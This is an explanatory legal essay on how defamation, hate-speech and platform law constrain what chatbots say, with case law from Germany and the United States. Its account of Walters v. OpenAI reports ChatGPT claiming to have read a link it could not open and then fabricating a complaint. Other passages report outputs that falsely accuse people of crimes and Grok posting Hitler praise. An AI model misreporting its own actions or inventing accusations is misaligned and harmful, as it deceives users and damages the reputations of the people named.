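# Hate speech and defamation law as a constraint on what chatbots say

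## How the law reaches what a chatbot says

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok write a new reply to each question, and some replies damage people's reputations or attack people for their religion or origin. Few laws specify what a chatbot's replies may contain. Developers, the companies that train the models and offer the chatbots, still end up in court because older laws on defamation and hate speech and newer laws on online services can make them pay for some of what their chatbots write.

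In one invented example, a user asks about Anna Keller, a bookkeeper, and the chatbot replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019, though no such trial took place. In another, a user asks about a religious minority, and the chatbot replies that its members are vermin whom their neighbours should drive out.

Keller can sue for money and ask a court to forbid the developer to repeat the claim. In some countries, including Germany, defamation is also a crime, so she could go to the police. The second output names nobody. A defamation claimant has to show that the statement refers to her, and one member of a faith with millions of followers is very unlikely to be able to do so. Public authorities would therefore have to act instead: a prosecutor where the law punishes incitement, a regulator of online services, or a court with power to block access. In the United States, the First Amendment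 protects most speech of this kind, so perhaps nobody could act.

Both examples have real counterparts. The American activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. According to his complaint, as Judge Adams (2026) recounts it in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google's AI stated in one of them that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that the outputs are true. For hate speech, *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) describes how Grok praised Hitler and used the name "MechaHitler" in replies to users of the social network X in July 2025, after which xAI apologised.

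### Why chatbots make false statements about people

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns it learned in a large body of text. It can look things up only if the developer has connected it to a search tool. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that when reliable information is missing, the model fills the gap, sometimes with invented facts or sources. Such false statements are usually called hallucinations.

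Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason for this. They prove that a model's error rate in writing sentences is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting true sentences from false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to sort them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Criminal records are similar, since nothing in the name Anna Keller reveals whether she has a conviction. People who appear rarely in the training text are probably at most risk of a wrong guess, and these are often private individuals.

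Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer on such a test scores the same as a blank, so guessing can only raise the score. The researchers propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer gains one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

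*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. One is that human raters, whose preferences shape a model's later training, tend to favour answers that agree with them. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof matters less for Keller than it seems to, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would fail to match the truth but would never defame anyone. The practical question is how readily a model should guess about people, which a developer can partly control.

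Many chatbots now answer partly from retrieved text. Software runs a web search and gives the model passages from the results, which the model uses to write a reply. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, work this way. Retrieval lowers the error rate, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing conclusive.

It also brings errors of its own. Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, by joining two largely accurate biographies with the word "however". In other cases the model adds something that no source contains. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that an AI Overview described him as sentenced to life in prison "according to Wikipedia". The Wikipedia article contained no such claim, according to his complaint as reported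 in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene's account remains an allegation, but a Munich court has found the same defect in AI Overviews about two German publishers, according to the trade news report *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, from PPC Land. An invented claim with a citation may well be worse for the person concerned than one without, because the citation gives readers a reason to believe it.

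### Defamation, hate speech and the branches of law

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that is communicated to someone else ("publication") and harms their reputation. A claimant must establish each of these elements and, in the usual American version set out by Quinn Emanuel, some degree of fault. A reply to a single user may count as publication if the law treats the developer as the speaker and the user is not the claimant. A true statement is not defamatory, however damaging, so Keller would have no claim if a court had really convicted her.

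Hate speech is expression that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. The term covers more than any one country's criminal law prohibits, and countries differ on which hate speech is illegal. Falsity matters less than it does in defamation. The vermin output is an insult and a call to action, and a court would not need to find that it states anything false. Holocaust denial, which France and Germany punish, is an exception because the offence depends on a false claim about history.

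Such outputs can lead to civil claims, criminal charges and regulatory action. The injured party brings a civil claim, controls the case and can settle it. A prosecutor brings criminal charges for the state, must prove them to a higher standard, and can charge individuals as well as companies. Regulatory duties cover how a company runs its service, so a regulator may act without a complaint from a victim. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), for instance, requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. A single output can lead to all three. If the chatbot had called Keller a fraudster and added that people of her faith always are, she could sue, a prosecutor could investigate, and a regulator could ask why the service keeps producing such replies.

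### Cost in place of command

A direct content rule sets out what a chatbot may or must say. One example would be a statute that forbade chatbots to discuss the criminal records of living people. It would apply to every such answer, true or false, and a developer could tell from its text what to change.

Defamation law makes a developer pay, in some circumstances, if its chatbot's answer about Keller is false and does harm. The law has no clause about chatbots and does not require a model to refuse questions about Keller, hedge, or search before answering. This makes it a de facto constraint, a rule that does not prescribe model behaviour but makes some outputs costly enough that a developer wants fewer of them. The size of the constraint is the developer's legal exposure, which is the expected cost of damages, fines, orders, prosecution and legal defence. The exposure from a type of output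 is roughly the number of times it occurs, multiplied by the chance that it leads to legal action and by the cost of that action.

Legal liability loosely resembles the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts points for wrong answers. A test that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" does not penalize a false accusation, but liability does. Unlike the scoring scheme, the law sets no confidence threshold in advance. The company pays damages months or years later and then has to work out what to change in its product. It may change too little, or it may stop the chatbot from discussing named people altogether.

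Legal exposure also depends on whether anyone notices what the chatbot said. Most chatbot replies reach one user on a private screen, and Keller may never learn of the one about her. A summary at the top of a search page can reach her customers. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google calls that output unreliable, and the objection has some merit because Starbuck's own case is that the AI makes things up.

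### Five channels of pressure

Exposure reaches developers by five routes, which differ in who can start them and whom they bind.

| Channel | Who starts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The person or company that the output harmed | The company that loses or settles the case |
| Court order | Usually the same claimant, often before any full trial | The defendant, for the statements that the order covers |
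| Fine | A regulator | The company, usually for how it runs the whole service |
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | Companies, and individuals such as executives |
| Blocking | A public authority or a court | Whoever controls access in that country, and through them the developer |

Damages are the most familiar of these and the hardest to predict. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company alleges cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims between $110 million and $210 million. OpenAI won a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, but only in May 2025, nearly two years after he filed it. Judge Adams refused in July 2026 to dismiss Starbuck's suit, but under Delaware's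 lenient test a complaint survives if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. A settlement can involve more than money. When Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta, the company reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

A court order restricts future statements, so it comes closer than damages to telling a developer what its product may say. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from making or spreading certain claims about a publisher. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), Google's AI Overview had wrongly described the firm as running subscription scams under shifting names. For each breach, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000, or members of its management face up to six months' detention. The court could impose this order because, according to the decision's headnotes,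 AI Overviews are Google's own content and fall outside the exemptions for companies that merely pass on other people's material. The order protects only the claimant, not other businesses that an AI Overview might confuse with a fraudulent one.

Under Article 74 of the DSA, the European Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine is for breaching the company's duties, so a single false or hateful reply would not normally be enough. It depends on whether the company looked for the problem and did something about it.

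Prosecutors can pursue people as well as companies. In February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office in an investigation that, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualised images. Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI, did not appear for questioning in April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that the prosecutor then asked investigating judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage that comes before any trial. Musk has called the case politically motivated. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported in late August that a deputy prosecutor was still calling for Musk's formal investigation, in a forthcoming book. No court has yet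 decided whether a company or its owner commits an offence when a chatbot denies the Holocaust, but a summons and a police search are burdens even without a ruling.

Courts can block a chatbot's posts without finding that anything in them was false. Turkish courts have blocked at least 12 of Grok's posts on X since February 2025, on grounds of national security and public order, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). The posts repeated allegations about officials and politicians, such as favouritism in hiring and fake diplomas. A politician elsewhere might sue for defamation over such claims and have to prove a case. Blocking a post removes one copy but doesn't change the model, which can still produce the same sentence for the next user. A Turkish court also ordered a block on Grok's entire account in September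 2025, though nobody has enforced it. Digital rights experts quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom fear that the authorities will go on to control how AI systems respond to particular subjects, which would be a direct content rule.

### Where a developer can respond

None of these channels changes a model by itself. The developer has to act, and it can do so at several points. Training determines what the model learns, including whether it responds with a guess or with "I don't know". The developer can also place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, for example to avoid unsourced claims about private people. An output filter, which is software outside the model, blocks or replaces certain outputs, so a developer under an order like the Munich one could use it to stop a particular claim without retraining the model.

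The last point is the product's availability, meaning which features exist, who may use them and in which countries. Governments can block access. Malaysia and Indonesia suspended access to Grok in January 2026 amid criticism of its sexual deepfakes, though that criticism concerned images rather than defamation or hate speech. On X, public image generation with Grok became a paid feature. *It's a Scam* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reported that France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, called that change a "scam" and said she hoped the courts would act quickly.

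## Whose statement it is: the developer's own or someone else's

If a newspaper falsely reports that Anna Keller committed fraud, she can sue the newspaper. Suing a search engine that merely links to the article is much harder, because somebody else wrote the words. European and American law both contain intermediary exemptions, which protect companies from liability for content that others supplied, but not for their own statements. A court therefore usually has to decide early on whether a chatbot's reply is the developer's own statement. If it is, the developer is in the same position as the newspaper. If the developer only passed on someone else's statement, it generally has to act in Europe once it learns of the problem, while in the United States it may never be required to act.

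Chatbot replies are hard to classify as either the developer's own statements or someone else's. The developer built the model, the user asked the question, and other people wrote the text that the model learned from or that a search tool retrieved. A court could plausibly call any of them the author. A developer treated as the author isn't automatically liable, since the statement may be true or harmless, but it loses the easiest defence, which is that someone else made the statement.

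### The AI Overviews about two publishers

The May 2026 judgment of LG München I against Google contains the most detailed reasoning on this question so far. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026 someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the name.

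The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Six days later, the same kind of search produced a different text about unexpected invoices after phone calls. Both versions cited a law firm's warning that was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

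The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

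German law allows an injunction against an "interferer", meaning anyone who causes or contributes to an unlawful harm, whether or not they were at fault. Vetrugno explains that a direct interferer is responsible for its own statements, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after notice of an obvious infringement. Google argued that it was also an indirect interferer and that the complaints had not revealed an obvious infringement.

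The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own content. It pointed out that the software had answered the question, organised the material under its own headings and added advice, none of which a list of links would do. Google had also chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The court gave most weight to the invented connection between the publishers and the other companies, which none of the linked pages contained.

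Google's AI Overviews often make statements that the linked pages don't support. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly. For 56% of those correct answers, the linked pages did not support what the overview said. Correct answers rarely lead to defamation suits, but given this figure, a citation under an AI-written claim seems to be weak evidence that someone else made the claim.

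### Why the older search-engine rulings did not protect Google

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check everything would threaten the existence of these services. A search engine also has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot easily find out whether an accusation is true. It therefore has to act only when a specific complaint reveals an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

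LG München I accepted this reasoning for lists of links but not for AI Overviews. People can navigate the internet with ordinary search results, so the overviews are a convenience. Google can also check an overview against its source pages without contacting anybody. Doing so here would have revealed the mistake, because the cited article was about different companies.

The 2013 decision on autocomplete was probably the more awkward precedent. The Federal Court of Justice accepted that search suggestions were Google's own, since Google's software produced them from other users' searches, but it required Google to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich judges replied that a suggestion gives the user a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. This does change what a reader learns, but it doesn't obviously explain why Google's liability should depend on a prior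 complaint for suggestions and not for overviews.

The court left open whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had not compared the overview with its sources even then. A later court could therefore accept much of the Munich reasoning and still give developers a chance to correct an output before they face an order. The Munich court did, however, refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by a German law firm, suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than the finding about authorship. A company that receives thousands of complaints can't reject the difficult ones just by saying that the error was not obvious.

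The judges also worried that the older rules would leave some victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the websites that Google had cited, because those websites had never accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would be liable for a less obvious one.

### Why the DSA's exemptions failed

The DSA exempts three activities from liability: transmitting other people's data, storing it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosting it. Under Article 6, hosting means storing information that a user supplied. A host is not liable for material it does not know is illegal, provided it removes the material promptly once it finds out. Google invoked these exemptions for the sentences about the publishers, which nobody had uploaded, and lost because the court found that it was doing more than hosting.

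Even a successful argument for the exemption would have given Google limited protection, because Article 6(4) allows national courts to order a host to end or prevent an infringement. LG München I noted that this covers civil injunctions. The exemption matters more when a claimant wants damages. In this case, the finding that the content was Google's own mattered mainly in German law, where it moved Google out of the indirect category.

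The court held that the EU's AI Act leaves civil claims intact and only gives people an additional route, a complaint to a market surveillance authority. The court did refer to the Act's definition of a "provider" when it explained why Google was responsible for its AI's statements.

### What the court ordered, and Google's appeal

The order prohibits eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, including claims of scams, links to the other companies, subscription traps and failure to answer letters. It forbids these claims as they appeared in the overviews, which the judgment reproduces, so Google can still write about the publishers and their unhappy customers.

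Because the factual claims were seriously damaging, the court required Google to show that they were true. Google cited bad reviews on rating sites as evidence for some of them, but anonymous reviews were not enough. The publishers lost on the claim that they collaborated with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and they had not shown that it was false. They also lost on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner, because neither overview said this. At most, readers might have inferred it. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

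By then the offending texts had disappeared, which Google attributed to a revision through machine learning. The court granted the order anyway, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. That standard is hard to meet for a system that writes a new text for every search. The court also declined to limit the order to Germany, since EU rules provide for the recognition of judgments in other member states.

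The ruling is still provisional. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that full proceedings would have to follow unless Google accepts the injunction as final. Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how AI Overviews work in general. No decision on the appeal appears to have come out yet.

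### Disagreement among German courts

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same kind of product (LG Berlin II, 2026). It rejected a perfume distributor's claim over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court found that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write content of its own. It reasoned that the links and previews make this clear, so the company need not distance itself from the text. The court added that the company does not control what the summary contains, which depends on what third parties have published.

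The conflict comes partly from the different laws involved. The question in trademark law is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and a search engine that lists imitation perfumes isn't advertising them as its own. The perfume distributor also did not argue that the search engine company had ignored a complaint. And the Berlin summaries reported comparisons that the perfume sellers had actually made, whereas the Munich overviews contained an accusation that appeared in none of the sources.

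Even allowing for those differences, the courts disagree about who controls the output. The Munich judges looked at who designs and runs the system, while the Berlin judges looked at who wrote the underlying material. Munich's approach seems clearly better for an invented accusation, because the accusation doesn't come from any underlying material. Berlin's description is more persuasive for a summary that stays close to its sources.

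Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the company's own would encourage excessive moderation. The firm also cites the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as authored by the AI provider. That argument is weak because a voluntary transparency code is not meant to settle who is liable for defamation.

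Most of the other German rulings are closer to the Munich ruling. Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and sees the courts converging. The Hamburg decision was an order over a chatbot's fabrication. The Frankfurt court, however, accepted liability only in principle, and PPC Land reports that it dismissed the case because the overview was not false. The Hamm court based its ruling on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give the first authoritative guidance.

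A regional court in Aachen has since issued an interim order over AI Mode, the part of Google's search that answers questions with a longer AI-written text. Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* how the feature attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of it, 28 August 2026, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter in September also failed. The court held Google responsible as an interferer. Keller would face the same problem if AI Mode confused her with a convicted fraudster who shared her name.

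### Section 230 and the creation of content

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". The Act defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A developer that helped create a statement therefore loses protection for it, even if a website or user also contributed. Unlike a European host, a company that qualifies for protection keeps it after the victim complains.

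Almost every website arranges or formats what its users post, so courts have had to decide how much involvement counts as development. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a flat-sharing site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site required users to answer questions about matters such as their sex and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect these questions, which allegedly led to housing discrimination, but did protect the site from liability for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

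A developer could argue that its model only processes other people's text at a user's request, and that no employee chose the accusation. An appeals court accepted a similar argument about search results in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). A Google preview had placed a phrase about indecency with a child directly before a man's name, although it came from a different case. The court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only displayed excerpts from someone else's page.

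The argument works less well for a chatbot, because the model composes the sentence. If it invents Keller's conviction, no other provider supplied that information, so the developer does not seem to be passing on anyone else's content. The model learned English from other people's writing, but that does not make them responsible for what it writes about Keller. The developer has a stronger case when the model retrieves an article and reports its contents. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a model's output. OpenAI's win against Walters did not settle that question, because it rested on the ordinary requirements of defamation.

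### Quotation, summary, merger and dictation

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reported Keller's conviction and a chatbot quotes the sentence word for word, with quotation marks and a link, much like an ordinary search preview. Section 230 would probably protect the developer, and a German court could well apply the 2018 ruling. The protection becomes doubtful if the chatbot introduces the quotation with "Yes, she is a fraudster", since the newspaper did not write that. The developer loses it if the model made up the quotation, as Keene alleges happened with Wikipedia.

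A faithful summary of the same article is a harder case. The Munich court considered claims that might have come from real customer reviews, and held that Google had made them its own by rewording them. By that reasoning, a developer is responsible for an accurate paraphrase of a false source. But Keller can sue the newspaper, so the concern about victims with nobody to sue doesn't apply here. A court that followed the Berlin approach would probably treat the summary as the newspaper's content in another format. An American court could go either way, because the model wrote every word but the newspaper supplied the false accusation that makes the statement unlawful.

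Now suppose both sources are accurate. One describes Keller's bookkeeping business, the other describes the trial of a different Anna Keller, and the chatbot merges them into one biography. Microsoft's Bing did this to Jeffery Battle. Neither source contains the falsehood that harms Keller, so the developer's system created it. The Munich ruling covers this situation almost exactly. *O'Kroley* helps an American developer somewhat, since the harm there also came from putting unrelated text side by side, but the preview in that case added no sentence stating that the two texts belonged together.

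Finally, a user may dictate the accusation and ask the chatbot to correct the spelling. The developer then resembles the maker of a word processor, and the user is clearly the author. If only the user sees the reply, nobody learns anything new from it. A copyright ruling by LG München I (2025) supports a similar view. It holds the operators of a language model responsible for infringing outputs because they control those outputs, but accepts that control can pass to a user who provokes the output, though simple prompts are not enough for this.

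Many requests fall between dictation and an open question. A user might ask for an article about "Keller's fraud conviction", and the model might add a court, a sentence and a remorseful statement to the judge. Under Section 230's "in part" wording, the developer could be responsible for those details, which make the accusation believable, even though the user supplied the accusation itself. The same would probably be true in Germany, where a short request like this looks more like a simple prompt than an attempt to provoke a particular text.

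### Whether outputs are protected speech

If an output is the developer's own statement, the developer may claim freedom of expression for it. LG München I accepted that Google, although a foreign company, can in principle rely on the free-speech guarantee in Germany's constitution. That guarantee protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact. The court classified the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion because it mixed fact with judgment, and then weighed Google's interest in expressing it against the publishers' interest in their reputation.

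Google lost for two reasons. First, the opinion was based on a connection with the other companies that did not exist, and a false factual basis reduces the protection any speaker would receive. Second, the court gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it. The opinion did not express the conviction of anyone at Google, and the court regarded AI-supported search mainly as a business activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

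The false fact would probably have been enough to decide the case. The point about algorithms would matter more for an opinion based on true facts, for example if a chatbot looked up Keller's fees correctly and called them a rip-off. A human reviewer could say so freely in Germany, but the Munich reasoning would give the chatbot's developer weaker protection for the same sentence. That seems bad for users, who may want a frank assessment and don't much care whether anyone at the company believes it. The court still allowed some protection, relying on freedom of expression when it refused to prohibit the claim that readers could only have inferred.

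In the United States, the classification would matter most for hateful outputs. The First Amendment allows damages for defamation when the speaker was sufficiently at fault, so Keller could sue even if the output were generally protected speech. A law against the output that called a religious minority vermin would be much harder to uphold if the First Amendment covers what chatbots write, either as the developer's expression or as information that users have a right to receive. Developers may also find it awkward to defend an output as their own expression while arguing under Section 230 that someone else provided it.

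## When a false answer is defamatory, and what warnings change

If a court accepts that the sentence about Anna Keller's fraud conviction is the developer's own statement, she still has to prove the other elements of defamation, beginning with whether the sentence identifies her. The court will also ask whether a reasonable reader would take the sentence as fact and, unless the law presumes harm, whether it damaged her reputation.

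A name usually identifies someone, and sometimes other details do too. Browning cites an Arkansas newspaper that reported the indictment of the lawyer Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict for the man in the photograph. A chatbot that describes a different woman's conviction but adds Keller's employer and home town has probably identified Keller.

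An answer can also be defamatory because of what it leaves out, which Browning calls "libel by omission". If a court had acquitted Keller, an answer that mentioned only the charge would be literally true but misleading. Opinions are safer, although a torts casebook, CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, notes that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies undisclosed facts. "I wouldn't hire Keller" is probably legally harmless, but adding "given her record" implies that she has one.

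The casebook also quotes a 1971 Pennsylvania decision, under which a statement is read as "the average persons among whom it is intended to circulate" would understand it. For a chatbot, that is nearly everyone. The choice of reader mattered a great deal in the leading American case.

### The conversation in Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to be the first lawsuit over a defamatory chatbot output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Mark Walters hosts two American radio shows about gun rights. The output went only to his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation.

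OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from ChatGPT's logs. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only the link.

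ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit against an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer for embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, and it said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

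Walters had never held either post, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters and then for the whole complaint, and it fabricated both. The fake complaint carried the case number of an unrelated lawsuit. Riehl searched for reports of the accusation and found none. He then called the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who told him that ChatGPT had made it up. This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

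Riehl had been warned several times that ChatGPT could be wrong. He had accepted OpenAI's terms of use in January 2023 and again on the day of the conversation, when he bought a subscription. In those terms, OpenAI cautioned that an output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and advised users to check it. During the conversation, a similar warning stayed below the text box, and ChatGPT told him that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. He also knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" replies.

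The parties disagreed about what Riehl had believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he had known immediately that the summary was wrong. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point." Riehl had begun to wonder whether ChatGPT had found a second lawsuit in files that were not public. His business partner thought the accusation could be true. The two accounts are compatible, because Riehl knew that the text did not summarise the complaint he had sent but still suspected his friend of embezzlement for a while.

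### Why OpenAI won

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as "actual facts", according to passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. She relied on OpenAI's general warnings, ChatGPT's replies about the link and its own cutoff date, and Riehl's experience with the product. Yaron Dori, a technology lawyer, reports that she also cited OpenAI's expert, who partly blamed Riehl's prompts and his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings". Cason also held that the output could not be defamatory because Riehl had not believed it.

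This is the most questionable part of the ruling. As Quinn Emanuel point out, the court's reasonable reader has "time for reflection", so what Riehl found out over the next 90 minutes counted in OpenAI's favour. But an accusation does most of its damage when people act on it without checking, and few users sit on the organisation's board or can telephone its head. Browning doubts that a reader without Riehl's background knowledge would have reached the same conclusion, and Pennsylvania's average-reader test might well have led to a different result. On summary judgment, a court must also view disputed facts in favour of the party opposing it, so Riehl's testimony about his suspicions was arguably a matter for a jury.

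The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no expert to rebut him. Walters argued instead that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability rather than negligence. A clinic at New York University's law school had proposed a test between these two positions, urging the court to ask whether a different design would have prevented the statement, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025).

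Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. She noted that his programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation before ChatGPT's output. The objection seems reasonable, because arguing about gun laws on the radio does not obviously make a host a public figure on the subject of embezzlement. Even if the court had accepted it, Walters would still have lost because he lacked evidence of negligence.

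The third ground was damages. Georgia law presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains that Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him, and that Cason held this was enough to rebut the presumption. Walters could not claim punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction or retraction first, and he had not. He argued that a request would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract in one chat what it had written in another. That argument is fair for a private conversation, but a request would also have given OpenAI the chance to prevent a repeat.

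The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the facts of the case were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Even with those facts, OpenAI had at least six defence lawyers from three firms, according to Eric Goldman's blog, in a case about a false answer that one sceptical reader saw.

### Whether a general warning is enough

If warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, the blog observes, defamation suits over AI are effectively finished. The argument for that result has three premises:

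1. The developer has told the user that any answer may be wrong.
2. A reasonable user who knows this does not take a particular answer as fact.
3. If no reasonable user takes the answer as fact, it cannot defame anyone, even a person who never saw the warning.

The first premise was true of Riehl. Other users may accept the terms of use without reading them, though a line below the text box is harder to miss. Outputs also reach people who have never used the chatbot. Before he sued Google, Robby Starbuck sued Meta over claims by its AI that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He learned of the claims from a screenshot somebody had posted on X, which had more than 600 views, according to his complaint. Those viewers may not have accepted Meta's terms, and a screenshot may leave out the warning.

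Users may also see a warning and not believe it. Riehl testified that he did not believe ChatGPT's statement that it had no internet access, because its other replies convinced him otherwise. OpenAI's lawyers treated the refusal to open the link as a warning sign. But ChatGPT then said it had read the document, and a user could reasonably have concluded that the second attempt had worked.

The second premise is the weakest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh compares chatbots with newspapers. A newspaper that falsely calls a man a child molester can't escape liability by printing a front-page notice that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information. Calling the claim a rumour doesn't protect the newspaper either, even though the word tells readers that the claim may be untrue. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law,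 people who repeat a libel can be liable even if they say they don't believe it.

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular one. Suppose an employer knows that a chatbot is right about 90% of the time when it describes people's criminal records. After reading the warning, the employer still has good reason to think Keller was probably convicted of fraud. Even a 10% chance of a conviction might lead the employer to hire a different bookkeeper, so an accusation can harm someone even when the reader seriously doubts it.

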